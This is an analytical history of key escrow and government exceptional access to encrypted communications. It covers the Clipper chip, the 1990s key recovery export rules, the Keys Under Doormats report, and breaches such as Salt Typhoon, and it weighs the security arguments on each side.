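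According to the National Academies, the alternatives officials had considered were to do nothing and risk losing wiretaps as encryption spread, or to promote weak encryption and leave businesses exposed. Clipper was safer than an ordinary telephone, but less safe than the same device would have been without escrow, because escrow gave a thief or a corrupt official another place to get the key. Critics were comparing Clipper with a real alternative, since AT&T had been about to sell a device without escrow, although with a weaker cipher.

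Officials predicted that encryption would threaten wiretaps, but for a long time the prediction looked wrong. Blaze notes that, according to official figures, police encountered encryption in only six of 3,194 wiretaps in 2010, and that it never prevented them from getting the evidence. These figures leave out any wiretaps that investigators did not seek because they expected encryption, but the recorded problem was still far smaller than officials had feared.

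Time (1994) reported in March that two-thirds of the 1,000 Americans in a Time/CNN poll thought the privacy of phone calls was more important than preserving police wiretaps. When the pollsters told people about Clipper, 80% opposed it. The 80% figure must depend partly on how the pollsters described the chip, but the two-thirds were answering a general question.

### A thousand-dollar device and nearly free software

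NIST estimated that the escrow system would cost $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run. For the 9,000 telephones the FBI wanted to buy, the running cost would have been nearly $1,800 per telephone per year, more than the price of the telephone. A million users would have reduced this to $16 each. The same escrow agents also held keys for the Tessera card, by then renamed Fortezza, and the NSA invited bids for 750,000 cards, mainly for a Defense Department messaging network. The military was therefore a large potential customer, but the government still had to persuade everyone else.

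The government had two main incentives to offer, its own orders and easier exports. The orders won over AT&T. Sessions had told the National Security Council that AT&T's device would cost about $1,000 with either DES or Clipper inside, half the price of the secure telephones agencies already used. So escrow did not add to the price, and the device was a bargain for the government. But private customers were used to ordinary telephones, and both people on a secret call needed a device.

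Computer users had a cheaper choice than Clipper. By the 1990s, as Blaze points out, software could often do the encryption at almost no cost for each extra copy. Clipper required special hardware, which made encryption expensive again. A Fortezza card cost as little as $69, but one large company told the National Academies that most of its desktop computers had no slot for one, so it would have had to modify them. Hardware is also harder to fix than software, because correcting a mistake may mean opening the machine and replacing a chip.

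The government had chosen hardware to enforce escrow because anyone who removed the escrow feature from a program could send the altered program to everybody else. A secret cipher would not have stayed secret in software either, because programmers can work backwards from a finished program to the method inside it. Clipper therefore had to be a chip, though NIST invited software companies in August 1993 to help find a secure way to do escrow in software.

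The other incentive, easier exports, mattered more to the software industry. American law treated encryption as a munition, and companies needed a State Department licence to sell it abroad. Blaze describes escrow as an incentive offered alongside these controls, since it gave companies a strong cipher they could still export. Software with 40-bit keys was also easy to export, but by 1996 someone had broken a 40-bit key in about a week with a single workstation. A foreign company could therefore buy weak American encryption, strong American encryption whose keys were held by two US government offices, or a product from a supplier elsewhere. Many foreign products already offered DES.

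Eight industry organisations and 28 individuals told NIST that the standard would hurt American companies in foreign markets. NIST answered that companies could still make other products, and could already export escrowed ones, under licence, to American firms and individuals working abroad. That was little help to companies that wanted to sell to foreigners. The National Academies thought foreign governments highly unlikely to buy escrowed equipment for secure communications, and criticised the administration for having no coherent international plan. Walker (1994), of the computer-security company Trusted Information Systems, told Congress that export controls put American products at a disadvantage in a rapidly growing market. Companies with this complaint wanted looser controls, and an exception for escrowed products was a poor substitute because foreigners would probably refuse to buy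 them.

By early 1996 AT&T had sold 10,000 to 15,000 of its telephone security devices, including models without a Clipper chip. The model with only Clipper went mainly to the US government. If the government bought the 9,000 devices it had planned to, everyone else bought at most 6,000 of any kind. In a note to a photograph of the device, *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*, Blaze writes that the government was the only major customer and that most of its units sat unopened in storage for over ten years. Escrow does not fully explain the low sales, because the models without it also sold poorly.

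### Gore's letter and the 1996 report

Gore (1994), then vice president, wrote on 20 July to Maria Cantwell, a congresswoman who opposed Clipper and whose district included Microsoft's headquarters. He said Clipper was a standard for telephones, not for computer or video networks. For those networks, he promised to work with industry on a voluntary, exportable escrow system that could run in software. Private companies could hold the keys, and any key holder who released one without legal authority should be strictly liable. The new system would not rely on a secret algorithm, although NIST had called a secret algorithm essential to key escrow five months earlier.

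The Los Angeles Times' *Effort to Control Computer Data Encoding Ended* (1994) reported Vice President Gore's letter as a retreat and a significant victory for the software industry. EFF (1994) called Clipper "a dead end". Senator Patrick Leahy disagreed, writing in *Statement of Patrick Leahy on Vice President Gore's Clipper Chip Letter* (1994) that the letter "represents no change in policy". He was right that the administration still wanted key escrow and supported Clipper for telephones. The standard had never covered more than telephone systems, and Gore promised only to study the export rules. But for future systems, Gore had given up several features that companies disliked, including the secret cipher and the compulsory hardware.

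NIST told the Senate that the standard should remain in effect regardless of how many private users adopted it, because it protected federal information well. Clipper could protect that information, but it would not help police investigate drug dealers if only federal offices used it.

In 1996 a National Academies committee advised the government to try escrow on its own communications and stop promoting it aggressively to everyone else. Its main reason was that nobody knew whether the market would accept escrow. Nobody had run such a system on a large scale either, and the people with most to hide could easily avoid it. The committee also worried that imposing one solution would hold back new products. It recommended letting companies export 56-bit DES easily, and encrypting mobile calls between the handset and the ground station. Police with a warrant could still have listened at the ground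 station, where the call was unencrypted, and nobody would have needed to store the callers' keys.

Blaze later judged that key escrow would probably have failed even with a more robust mechanism. The dates support him, since industry had objected by September 1993 and the poll appeared in March 1994, both before he circulated his paper. The flaw also gave ordinary buyers no reason to avoid Clipper. His argument about the cost of hardware is convincing for computers, where software was a real alternative. He also argued that a growing database of keys would be too attractive a target. This is harder to assess because Clipper never had enough users to test it, and the National Academies thought a well-funded escrow agent might protect keys better than their owners did.

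Clipper's users had little reason to want escrow, even if the key database had been perfectly safe. Companies had reason to keep spare keys to their encrypted files, but nobody needs a spare key to a telephone call, because both parties have already heard it. The National Academies found that individuals and businesses had little need for this kind of access to their communications, and thought they were unlikely to adopt escrow voluntarily on a large scale.

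## 1995 to 2000: moving the keys to private companies

In August 1995, the administration proposed the software system with private custodians that Gore had promised. It would let companies export encryption software with keys of up to 64 bits if approved custodians held copies of the keys, according to NIST's *Export Criteria Discussion Draft* (1995). The limit for easy export had been 40 bits.

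A fuller version that November, the *Draft Software Key Escrow Encryption Export Criteria* (1995), set ten conditions. The cipher could not be secret. Custodians needed certification from the US government, or from a foreign government that had a formal agreement with it. The software had to refuse to encrypt until a custodian had its key, and its output had to identify the custodian and the key so that police would know whom to ask. The software could exchange encrypted messages only with other escrowed products, which would have cut a foreign buyer off from anyone using ordinary encryption.

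The draft kept the 64-bit limit on keys and forbade encrypting a message several times, which would have bypassed the limit. The limit was odd, since escrow gives police the key whatever its length. A short key helps a government only if the escrow fails or if the government wants to read messages without asking the custodian. Buyers would have had a shorter key than Clipper's 80 bits, and a third party would still have held a copy.

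By 1997 the usual name for such schemes was key recovery. Denning and Branstad published a taxonomy of "key escrow" systems in 1996 and titled the 1997 version *A Taxonomy for Key Recovery Encryption Systems*. In some of the new systems, unlike in Clipper, the custodian held a single key of its own that could unlock many users' session keys, so it did not need a copy of each user's key.

### Export permission in return for key recovery

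The Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration followed on 30 December 1996 with a rule, *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996). Commerce took over export control of most commercial encryption from the State Department. The rule allowed companies to export products with key recovery, using keys of any length, after a single review if they named an acceptable custodian.

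The rule also let companies export 56-bit encryption without key recovery for two years, until 31 December 1998. In return, a company had to submit a plan, with milestones, for developing or selling products with key recovery. To keep the permission, it had to report its progress every six months.

Would-be custodians had to give the bureau the names, birth dates and social security numbers of everyone with access to keys. Those people needed a clean criminal record and a good credit check, or a recent security clearance. The custodian had to release a key within two hours of a request from a government agency with legal authority, keep the request confidential, and log it for the bureau to audit. If it went out of business, it had to pass everything to another approved custodian.

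Some of these safeguards were weaker than Clipper's, which had involved two agencies and double-locked safes. A private custodian could either encrypt its stored keys or limit access to them through "reasonable measures", such as combination locks. No single person's failure was supposed to expose the keys, but splitting them was only one of several methods the rule suggested.

Private custody addressed some of the distrust of federal custodians, because a bank or software company does not report to the president and its customers can leave. But the bureau approved each custodian and could withdraw approval, and the custodian had to give the government keys on two hours' notice without the user's knowledge. People who had worried about a burglary at the Treasury may have felt safer, but those who worried about improper government requests had little reason to feel that way.

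### Britain and the OECD

Britain's Conservative government published a similar plan through its Department of Trade and Industry (DTI) in March 1997. DTI's *Licensing of Trusted Third Parties for the Provision of Encryption Services* (1997) proposed that companies offering encryption services to the public would need a licence, and that operating without one would be a crime. Customers could still choose other forms of encryption. When a minister signed a warrant for a customer's key, the company would have an hour to deliver the key to a central government office.

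The British plan gave customers more protection than the American rule. A company would be strictly liable, up to a limit, if a customer's key leaked. The customer would need to prove only that the key had leaked. A tribunal would then decide whether officials were to blame and should reimburse the company. In the consultation, 45% of respondents supported strict liability and 45% opposed it, according to DTI's summary of the 260 replies.

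The consultation paper also acknowledged that criminals might register with a custodian abroad. British police would then need help from that country's government, which might refuse if the request threatened its own security or concerned an offence it thought minor. The paper proposed agreements under which each country would issue its own warrant after considering the other's case. The DTI said that perhaps only the United States, France and Britain then had policies for trusted third parties with key escrow.

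The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted guidelines on encryption the same month. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council concerning Guidelines for Cryptography Policy* (1997) allows national policies to provide for lawful access to keys or plaintext. It adds that this does not imply governments "should, or should not, initiate legislation" for such access. Other principles favour user choice and market-led development. A government could therefore cite the guidelines for or against such legislation. They gave little support to the "worldwide key management infrastructure" that the American rule had envisaged.

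Britain dropped key escrow from its plans in March 1999, though The Register's *UK to drop key escrow from crypto rules* (1999) reported that opponents of escrow might have to find an alternative. In 2000 Parliament instead gave the authorities power to order people to decrypt data or hand over the keys. No custodian has to hold keys under this system, but the person under investigation learns of the order.

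### Two different reasons for a spare key

Officials in both countries argued that businesses also needed key recovery for their own files. Eleven cryptographers and computer scientists examined this argument in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997), a report dated 27 May 1997. They included Blaze, Bellovin and Whitfield Diffie, one of the inventors of public-key encryption, and several of them also worked on the 2015 report *Keys Under Doormats*. They considered what any system that met governments' requests would involve, and did not assess particular products.

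They took four requirements as given. Police would get access without the user's knowledge or consent. They would get keys quickly, within two hours under the American rules, at any time. Access would cover communications as well as stored files. And people all over the world would have to use the system, whether or not they wanted key recovery, because it would help police only if most encrypted data went through it.

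A company that has lost a key wants something quite different:

| | Company recovering its own data | Government investigating someone |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Stored files that it cannot recreate | Stored files and communications |
| Speed | Seldom urgent | Within two hours, at any time |
| Does the user know? | Usually, and often asks for the key | No |
| Who keeps the key | Often a colleague or local manager | An outside custodian, or a separate unit inside the company |

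If the key for a telephone call fails, the two devices detect the failure at once and agree on another. Losing the key to the only copy of a company's accounts is much more serious. But the company can guard against that by backing up the unencrypted accounts or giving the key to several employees, so even for stored data it has alternatives to a paid custodian. E-mail falls in between, because people use it to communicate but also keep the messages.

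So there was some market for recovering stored data and almost none for recovering communications. A product that did both would have sold companies a service they might want together with one they did not. It would also have made the recovery of stored data more open to misuse, because it would have hidden every release of a key from the key's owner. In an ordinary office, people may notice and complain when someone takes their key, and Abelson and colleagues called this vigilance the first line of defence against misuse.

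They found a similar problem with signature keys, which people use to prove that they wrote a message or agreed to a contract. Anyone with a copy can forge the owner's signature. An owner who loses a signature key can cancel it and get another, so there is no reason to keep a spare, and police do not need one to read messages. The DTI said it did not want keys used only for signing, but some keys both sign and encrypt, so a custodian could still end up holding signature keys.

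### Risks, scale and cost

A custodian's employees might sell keys, or give them up under blackmail. Abelson and colleagues also worried that institutions would misuse their access. A national police force, for example, might use it to help its own country's companies. Custodians would also be a new target for outsiders, because one custodian might hold the keys to many customers' most valuable data. Thieves could find the right custodian by using the same labels that police relied on.

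Key recovery for communications also removes forward secrecy, the protection that two devices get by deleting a session key after use. Once both have deleted the key, someone who later breaks into one of them cannot steal it. Key recovery requires someone to keep that key, or the means of recovering it, for as long as police might ask for it. During those years the custodian might relax its security, go bankrupt or sell itself to one of its customers' competitors.

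The system's design could limit the damage, but safer designs took more work or money. Encrypting every session key under one custodian's public key is easy to build and check, but anyone who steals the matching private key can open everything. Abelson and colleagues noted that several commercial products worked almost exactly this way. A custodian could use a separate key for each customer, but would then have to create and distribute all of them. It could also split keys with a second custodian, but that would at least double the cost of custody.

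Releasing a key was also difficult. The custodian would have to check the officer's identity, the court order, and the user and dates it covered, then find the right key, send it securely and record what it had done. The United States alone had more than 17,000 law-enforcement agencies, so staff would rarely know the person asking. If officers proved their identity with digital signatures, a thief who obtained one officer's signature key could use it to request other people's keys. The custodian would have two hours to respond, which might not be enough time to resolve doubts about a request.

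Abelson and colleagues expected a worldwide system to involve thousands of products and custodians, about 100 million internet users by 2000, and hundreds of billions of session keys. They suggested that it might cost many billions of dollars, but did not calculate a total. As a rough calculation, a custodian that keeps two people on duty for all 168 hours of the week needs $2 \times 168 / 40 = 8.4$ full-time employees. If 1,000 custodians had shared the thousand or so wiretap orders that American courts issued each year, each would have handled about one a year. Searches of stored files and keys lost by customers would have added work, but the staff would still have spent most of their time waiting.

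### What they argued and what they could point to

The best argument in the 1997 report is that a stored key can leak, a risk that deleting the key would remove. This holds whether one custodian keeps the key or five do, and whether they work for the government or a bank. Key recovery therefore adds a risk to communications, but the argument doesn't establish how large that risk is.

The size of the risk matters a great deal. If each custodian has a 1% chance of a serious leak each year, and the years are independent, a customer whose key stays with one custodian for ten years faces a risk of $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or about 9.6%. With 1,000 custodians, about ten would leak in an average year. If the annual chance is 0.01%, the customer's ten-year risk is about 0.1%, and one of the 1,000 custodians would leak about once a decade. Many people would reject the first system and accept the second. Abelson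 and colleagues had no data to show which rate was more realistic, because nobody had run such a system on a large scale.

Their main example was Clipper, in which researchers had found several failures even though the NSA had designed it. This is good evidence that key escrow is difficult to get right. It is weaker evidence for their warning that hidden flaws would let outsiders read people's data, because the flaw Blaze found damaged only the government's access. They named no custodian that had lost its customers' keys. They also wrote that their field did not know how to build a key escrow system securely at large scale. That was a strong reason not to require one in 1997, but it did not prove that building one was impossible.

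Their conclusions also depend on the four requirements. They doubted that a worldwide system would be safe even if each release could take a day. But a small system that covered only stored records and notified the records' owners of each release would avoid several of the problems they described.

### Denning's defence

Denning, the best-known academic supporter of key escrow, described in *Encrypting the Global Information Infrastructure* (1996) how archived keys could serve both owners and governments. Shortly after the 1997 report appeared, the journalist Rodger wrote in *Administration Supporter Having Second Thoughts On Encryption Plan* (1997) that she was changing her mind. She would not back key recovery, he reported, until its supporters showed that controls on encryption did more good than leaving it to the market.

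Denning replied on 6 June that her position had not changed. In *Declaration on Encryption Policy*, Denning (1997) still supported voluntary key recovery and most of the administration's export policy. She credited Clipper with "an extremely high level of security and low level of risk", but agreed that it was expensive and did not meet businesses' need to recover data. She thought newer industry products offered strong security at a reasonable cost. She opposed compulsory key recovery inside the United States because criminals' use of encryption did not yet justify it, but she did not rule it out for the future.

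She proposed running pilot projects and measuring the results. If key recovery turned out to be unsafe or too expensive, she wrote, that would be a reason to reject it. This was a fair reply to a report with so few measurements. But a pilot with a few thousand willing users could not have tested for the problems that Abelson and colleagues expected from millions of users and thousands of police forces, or shown whether criminals would use the system.

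Denning also studied whether police needed key escrow. In *Statement Before the Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Denning and Baugh (1997) described their study of encryption in organised crime and terrorism. Investigators who encountered encryption had usually been able to get the key from the suspect, break the code or rely on other evidence. The problem might have grown as encryption spread, but the evidence so far gave little support for a worldwide escrow system.

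Law-enforcement officials wanted to go further than she did. *FBI calls for mandatory key escrow; Denning on export ctrls* (McCullagh, 1997) reports that on the day of that testimony, 3 September 1997, officials told a Senate panel that every encryption product sold in the United States should include key escrow, "like an airbag in a car". An airbag protects the person who buys the car, whereas police access to keys mainly benefits other people. The demand also gave some support to people who had warned in 1993 that a voluntary scheme might become compulsory.

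### The export rules give way

By mid-1997 the administration had agreed to let companies export encryption of any strength, without key recovery, for financial uses. On 31 December 1998, the day the two-year offer was due to end, the Bureau of Export Administration dropped most of the remaining key recovery requirements. Exporters no longer had to name a custodian, submit plans for key recovery or report on their progress, but a technical review was still required.

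In January 2000 the Commerce Department let companies export encryption with keys of any length to most private customers abroad, again after a technical review. Companies could also sell retail encryption products to foreign governments. Exports to countries that the United States listed as sponsors of terrorism remained banned.

In July 1998 EFF demonstrated a machine, built for less than $250,000, that found a 56-bit DES key in under three days. The administration had been offering companies permission to export encryption with keys of this length in return for their work on key recovery, and that permission was now worth much less. In 1999 more than half of the House of Representatives sponsored a bill to loosen the export rules. That May a federal appeals court panel ruled that the controls on encryption source code violated the right to free speech, although the court later agreed to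 rehear the case.

The court ruling may have hastened the 2000 rule, but it came four months after the government had given up its key recovery conditions. Foreign competition more likely explains that earlier decision. In 1996 President Clinton had directed that the controls apply even where similar products were available abroad. Foreign availability therefore did not count in licensing decisions, but American companies still had to compete with foreign ones, most of which were free to leave key recovery out.

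After January 2000, a company could sell strong encryption to most of the world without a key custodian or a plan to find one. Easier exports had been the government's main incentive for companies to adopt key escrow, and the government had no comparable incentive to offer instead.

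## 2015 to 2026: the Keys Under Doormats report and what has happened since

After the United States relaxed its export rules in 2000, companies added strong encryption to many ordinary products, and police began to complain again. In October 2014, FBI director James Comey said companies should design their products so that officers with a court order could read encrypted data. In January 2015, after the murders at Charlie Hebdo magazine in Paris, British prime minister David Cameron said the country should not allow any means of communication that the government could not read even with a warrant.

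Neither man published a technical proposal, so Abelson and colleagues had to work out the likely requirements themselves for *Keys Under Doormats*, published on 6 July 2015. They applied these requirements to two products, a messaging app used around the world and a locked smartphone, and concluded that the demands were "unworkable in practice". They gave three technical reasons and added that the greatest obstacle might be legal and political.

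### Old messages and forged ones

The first problem was that exceptional access would undo recent security improvements. One was forward secrecy, which was already an issue in the 1997 report on key recovery. By 2015 companies were adopting it quickly.

Keys Under Doormats concluded that every known method of escrow with a third party was incompatible with forward secrecy, in which devices delete old session keys so that a later break-in can't expose earlier messages. If an intruder spends 30 days inside the computers of a messaging company whose app has forward secrecy before anyone notices, the intruder can read at most those 30 days of messages. Now suppose that each message also carries a copy of its session key, encrypted under a custodian's public key, and that someone stores the encrypted messages for a year so that police can look back that far. An intruder who also steals the custodian's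 private key can read $365 + 30 = 395$ days of messages, about 13 times as many. An intelligence agency that stole the key and had made its own recordings could go back further.

The other improvement was authenticated encryption, which uses one session key both to hide a message and to show who sent it. Alice's device computes a short tag $T_K(m)$ from the message $m$ and the session key $K$, and sends it with the encrypted message. Bob's device computes the tag again, and if the two tags match, the message came from someone who has $K$ and nobody altered it on the way. Normally only Alice and Bob have $K$, so Bob can be confident that Alice wrote it.

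If a custodian releases $K$ during the conversation so that police can listen, an officer can also use it to impersonate Alice. The officer can write a different message $m'$, compute $T_K(m')$, and send both to Bob, whose device will accept the message as Alice's. A thief with the key could do the same.

An app could use separate keys to encrypt and authenticate messages, and escrow only the encryption keys. Abelson and colleagues objected that this would double the computation and give programmers many more chances to make mistakes. The extra computation seems minor on a modern phone, but the mistakes could be serious.

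### More software, more mistakes

The second problem was complexity. Telephone wiretaps run on fairly similar equipment at companies that can usually afford to maintain it. Exceptional access to everything on the internet would require hundreds of thousands of developers around the world to add a feature that gave access only to authorized officers, and to keep it working whenever their products changed. Police would also use the feature in secret, which would make it harder to test.

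Even public, heavily used security software contains serious errors. About two-thirds of websites used the program OpenSSL to encrypt their connections. For two years it contained a flaw, later named Heartbleed, that left 17% of all websites open to data theft. The cause was a missing elementary check. In 1978, researchers published a method for two computers to identify each other, and nobody found the flaw in it until 1995.

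Neither error involved government access, so they cannot show how many more errors it would cause. Two of the report's other examples are more direct. American export rules in the 1990s had led companies to include deliberately weak encryption in web software. Some websites still accepted it in 2015 because their operators did not want to lose visitors with old software, and this caused new vulnerabilities. The NSA also tested telephone switches built to meet wiretapping requirements, and found security problems in every one submitted.

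### Where keys and records collect

The third problem was that somebody has to store whatever opens the data, and attackers will look for it. Abelson and colleagues relied on thefts from similar systems as evidence, since no large escrow system existed to provide a case of stolen keys.

For ten months in 2004 and 2005, someone tapped the mobile phones of about 100 senior members of the Greek government, including the prime minister. The intruder used wiretapping functions in a switch that Vodafone Greece had bought from Ericsson. The functions came with an upgrade in 2003. Vodafone had not ordered them, so it lacked the auditing tools that might have revealed their use. It discovered the wiretaps only because some text messages failed to arrive. The culprits were still unknown in 2015.

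Between 1996 and 2006, insiders at the Italian phone company Telecom Italia apparently enabled the wiretapping of about 6,000 people, or one in 10,000 Italians, including politicians, judges, journalists and business leaders. The motive seems to have been money, possibly through blackmail. Abelson and colleagues concluded that no major business or political deal in the country was truly private. That proportion alone does not prove their conclusion, but the victims were unusually important people.

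Good logs might have exposed the Greek wiretaps in days, but they would have helped less in Italy if the people who read them were involved in the wiretapping. Requiring two unconnected people to approve each wiretap, the same idea as Clipper's two escrow agents, would have been a better protection there.

The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) kept personnel records for much of the federal government. Many agencies relied on its insecure computers, so they lost sensitive data together when intruders got in. Three days after *Keys Under Doormats* appeared, OPM announced that the intruders had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people. Such records could help a foreign government pressure federal employees for years. Abelson and colleagues pointed out that those employees might include the people running a future exceptional-access system.

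### Whose police get access

Abelson and colleagues thought that "the greatest impediment to exceptional access may be jurisdiction". If Alice in the United States sends a message to Bob in Germany, both countries' police may want a copy of the session key. A British company whose app has users in China might have to give Chinese police access too. Somebody would then have to decide which governments respect the law enough to take part.

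A single international custodian would not solve this problem. If it released a key whenever one government asked, each government could read the messages of other countries' citizens. If it required both governments involved to agree, neither would get help in investigating the other's spies.

Phones raised a similar question because they travel with their owners. The United States could require every phone sold there to contain a key from the FBI, but visitors' phones would not have one. Installing a key at the border would be technically difficult, and other countries might install their own keys on American travellers' phones, along with spying software.

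Criminals could also get their software from a country that did not take part. To stop them, a government might have to certify messaging apps and block those it had not approved, as China blocked the anonymity network Tor. The United States and Britain had spent years opposing this kind of state control over the internet.

### Readable records, speed and regulated companies

Most of Keys Under Doormats concerns encrypted messages and phones, but three of its points also apply to stored records. The first is that direct access to readable data creates the same kind of target as access to keys. For example, Chinese agents had hacked Google's database of surveillance targets, presumably to find out which of their own people the Americans were watching. They could learn this without decrypting any e-mail, because the database showed which accounts the police had asked about.

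Second, Abelson and colleagues argued that police demands for rapid access would make it impractical to keep a key offline or split it between several people, as security engineers normally do with very valuable keys. Clipper's two-hour target had already led NIST to plan electronic delivery in place of safes and floppy disks. Whether splitting a key must always be slow is partly a technical question, and cryptographers had been working on faster methods since the 1990s. But a key that someone can use within minutes, at any time of day, has to be on a working computer, or in pieces on several computers.

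Third, many companies keep spare keys to their employees' laptops, and Abelson and colleagues conceded that such escrow works "tolerably well" for a company's own purposes, or in a reasonably well-regulated industry within a single jurisdiction. If a bank in London suspected one of its traders of fraud, for example, an investigator could have the police serve a decryption notice on the bank's chief executive.

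Key escrow works imperfectly even within a company. An employee may encrypt files with other software, fail to deposit the key properly, or claim to have forgotten the password. The custodian may be in another country or may be the opposing side in a lawsuit. Still, the concession that escrow can work within a company narrows the report's conclusion considerably. Keys Under Doormats objects to extending escrow to every kind of product and legal system, so a scheme for a few large companies in one country would need a separate assessment.

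### Questions for anyone proposing access

Abelson and colleagues ended with about two dozen questions that they wanted answered in detail before anyone drafted a law. They grouped these by stage:

| Stage | Some of the questions |
|---|---|
| Scope | Which systems would the rule cover? How could the design allow secret surveillance of a few suspects but prevent it for whole populations? |
| Design | What would the system cost, and what benefit would it bring? Could outsiders examine the technical details? What would happen to products already in use? |
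| Operation | Who would supervise compliance? Who would be liable if a fault exposed everybody's data? |
| Review | How would anyone measure effectiveness and abuse? Under what conditions would the programme end? |

*Keys Under Doormats* advised legislators to reject any return to the policies of the 1990s unless someone produced a concrete proposal and adequate answers to its questions. This puts the burden of proof on the government, which seems fair when it is asking everyone else to change their products. But some of the questions, such as those about cost and abuse, are hard to answer without a trial.

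### The replies

Comey had already rejected the word "backdoor". He wanted police to use the "front door", with clear rules and court orders, and he thought it safer to design access from the start than to add it later. Clear rules and court orders address the worry about secret or lawless access. They do less to address the technical worry, since an attacker who steals the key to a front door can use it too. Designing access early probably prevents some mistakes, but Clipper's designers built in escrow from the start and still made the checksum only 16 bits long.

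In February 2016, a court ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI get into an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. Apple objected, and the FBI dropped the case the following month after someone else found a way in. So the courts never settled whether the government could compel a company to write such software.

The National Academies returned to the subject in 2018 with *Decrypting the Encryption Debate*. The committee recommended neither requiring exceptional access nor ruling it out. It accepted that such access would weaken security to some degree and that its absence would hamper some investigations. It offered eight questions for judging a proposal, on matters such as effectiveness, security, privacy, cost and oversight. Several resemble the questions from 2015, but the committee also asked how well a proposal would give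 police the speed, scale and reliability they wanted, so a fairly safe proposal could still fail if it was of little use to them.

In 2019 a working group convened by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, looked for a part of the problem that people could agree on. Its members included former FBI and intelligence officials as well as Susan Landau, who co-wrote *Keys Under Doormats*. The group rejected two extreme positions: that nobody should look for ways to give police access, and that police cannot protect the public without access to everything. It suggested concentrating on data stored on mobile phones that police had already seized, and thought access to messages in transit might not offer an acceptable balance of risk and benefit.

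This choice avoids several of the difficulties described in the 2015 report. Police can unlock only the phones they have physically seized, and nobody has to intercept a live conversation. But the manufacturer would still have to keep something that opens millions of phones, and thousands of police forces would want to use it.

A different criticism was that Abelson and colleagues had shown the risks of exceptional access but had not compared them with its benefits. Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, technical officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, argued in a 2018 essay that security is a matter of degree, because every real system involves compromises. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, recalls that the officials also expected the details of any access scheme to become public anyway, and did not expect criminals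 simply to switch services when that happened.

The criticism is partly right. *Keys Under Doormats* does not estimate how often keys would leak or how much harm a leak would do. It also calls the likely gains for police "at best minor and tactical" without measuring them. Its evidence that the gains would be small is mostly historical. In 1992 the FBI warned that within three years encryption and other technology might leave no more than 40% of wiretaps intelligible, but nothing close to that happened.

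In 2018 the FBI admitted that it had greatly overstated the number of locked phones it could not open, because it had counted some of them more than once. Neither side had reliable figures for the crimes that access would solve or the harm it would cause, so a careful comparison was not possible. The government was better placed to estimate the crimes, since only the police knew which investigations had failed.

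### Salt Typhoon

By the 2020s, American telephone companies had run wiretap systems for decades under the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA). The law requires them to be able to intercept calls and messages when a court orders it, but not to hold customers' decryption keys. Police once attached equipment to a telephone line, but according to Nextgov's *FCC to vote on reversing telecom security rulemakings next month* (2025), they can now request data through secure log-in portals that the companies run.

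In 2024 investigators found that Chinese hackers, whom security researchers call Salt Typhoon, had broken into American telecom companies. Over two years the hackers reached at least nine companies and their systems for handling wiretap requests, according to Nextgov's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025). On 13 November 2024 the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) announced that the hackers had stolen customers' call records and obtained the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. The hackers had also copied some of the information that American police had requested under court orders. In April 2025 the FBI repeated these findings and asked the public for help identifying the hackers (FBI, 2025).

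The third item closely resembles the theft from Google. A government that knows whom the Americans are wiretapping can warn its agents or feed the listeners false information. The hackers reached the records even though the companies were large, which strongly supports the warning about concentrated targets.

It is less clear that the wiretap systems let the hackers in. Senator Maria Cantwell, to whom Gore had written about Clipper when she was a congresswoman, said in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Signal Under Siege* (2025) that the hackers had exploited the CALEA system and that it had become "an open door for Chinese intelligence". The two official announcements describe what the hackers took but not how they entered.

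The phone networks had serious weaknesses of their own. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) describes a June 2022 report commissioned by CISA that found "major structural vulnerabilities" in American networks. One was in SS7, an old signalling system that phone networks use. A former official told Gallagher that the hackers had used SS7 for some early reconnaissance, but not to break in. CISA withheld the report from the public for four years.

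Without CALEA, hackers could probably still have broken into these networks and stolen call records, which phone companies keep for their own purposes. But they would not have found a collection of court-ordered wiretap requests. The Salt Typhoon hacks show that a system for lawful access can give intruders more to steal, but they are weaker evidence that such a system makes the rest of a network easier to enter.

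The hackers also could not read messages for which the phone companies had no keys. In December 2024 CISA advised senior officials who might be targets to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging apps, which keep the keys on users' devices. Comey and Cameron had wanted governments to be able to read messages on these apps, and the US government was now relying on the apps to protect its staff.

### Who makes the custodian improve its security

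In January 2025, after the Salt Typhoon attack, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that CALEA obliged phone companies to secure their networks against unlawful access. In late November, under a new administration, it reversed the ruling and called it "unlawful and ineffective". The FCC said the companies had demonstrated stronger security since the attack, but its statement did not specify the improvements, according to Decipher's *Government, Private Sector Officials Mull Telecom Security Woes* (2025). Anna Gomez, the only Democrat on the commission, dissented and described the withdrawn rules as the FCC's only meaningful response to Salt Typhoon, according to eSecurity Planet's *FCC Drops Telecom Cyber Rules Despite China Espionage Warnings*.

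Robert Mayer of USTelecom, an industry trade association, argued against detailed rules at a Senate hearing on 2 December 2025. He said that attackers change their methods faster than officials can write requirements, and that checklists shift attention from managing risk to managing paperwork. Senator Ben Ray Luján had opened the hearing by criticising the FCC for relying on voluntary pledges. He said the networks were "no more secure" a year after the committee had first examined the attack. Both speeches are in the printed hearing, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Signal Under Siege* (2026).

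Mayer may be right about checklists, but a custodian that holds data on the government's orders pays to protect it, while much of the harm from a leak falls on the people in the records and on the police. Britain's 1997 plan for licensed key custodians had addressed this through strict liability. After the FCC's reversal, American phone companies still had to provide wiretaps but no longer had the broader duty to secure their networks that the FCC had read into the same law.

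A similar loss also occurred under government custody. On 17 February 2026 the FBI began investigating unusual activity on a network it used to manage wiretaps and other surveillance. The network held data from electronic surveillance and personal details about people under investigation. The intruders had used a commercial internet provider's infrastructure to get past the FBI's security controls, according to Insurance Journal's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026). On 23 March the Justice Department classified the breach as a "major incident", a legal category for breaches likely to harm national security or expose a lot of personal information.

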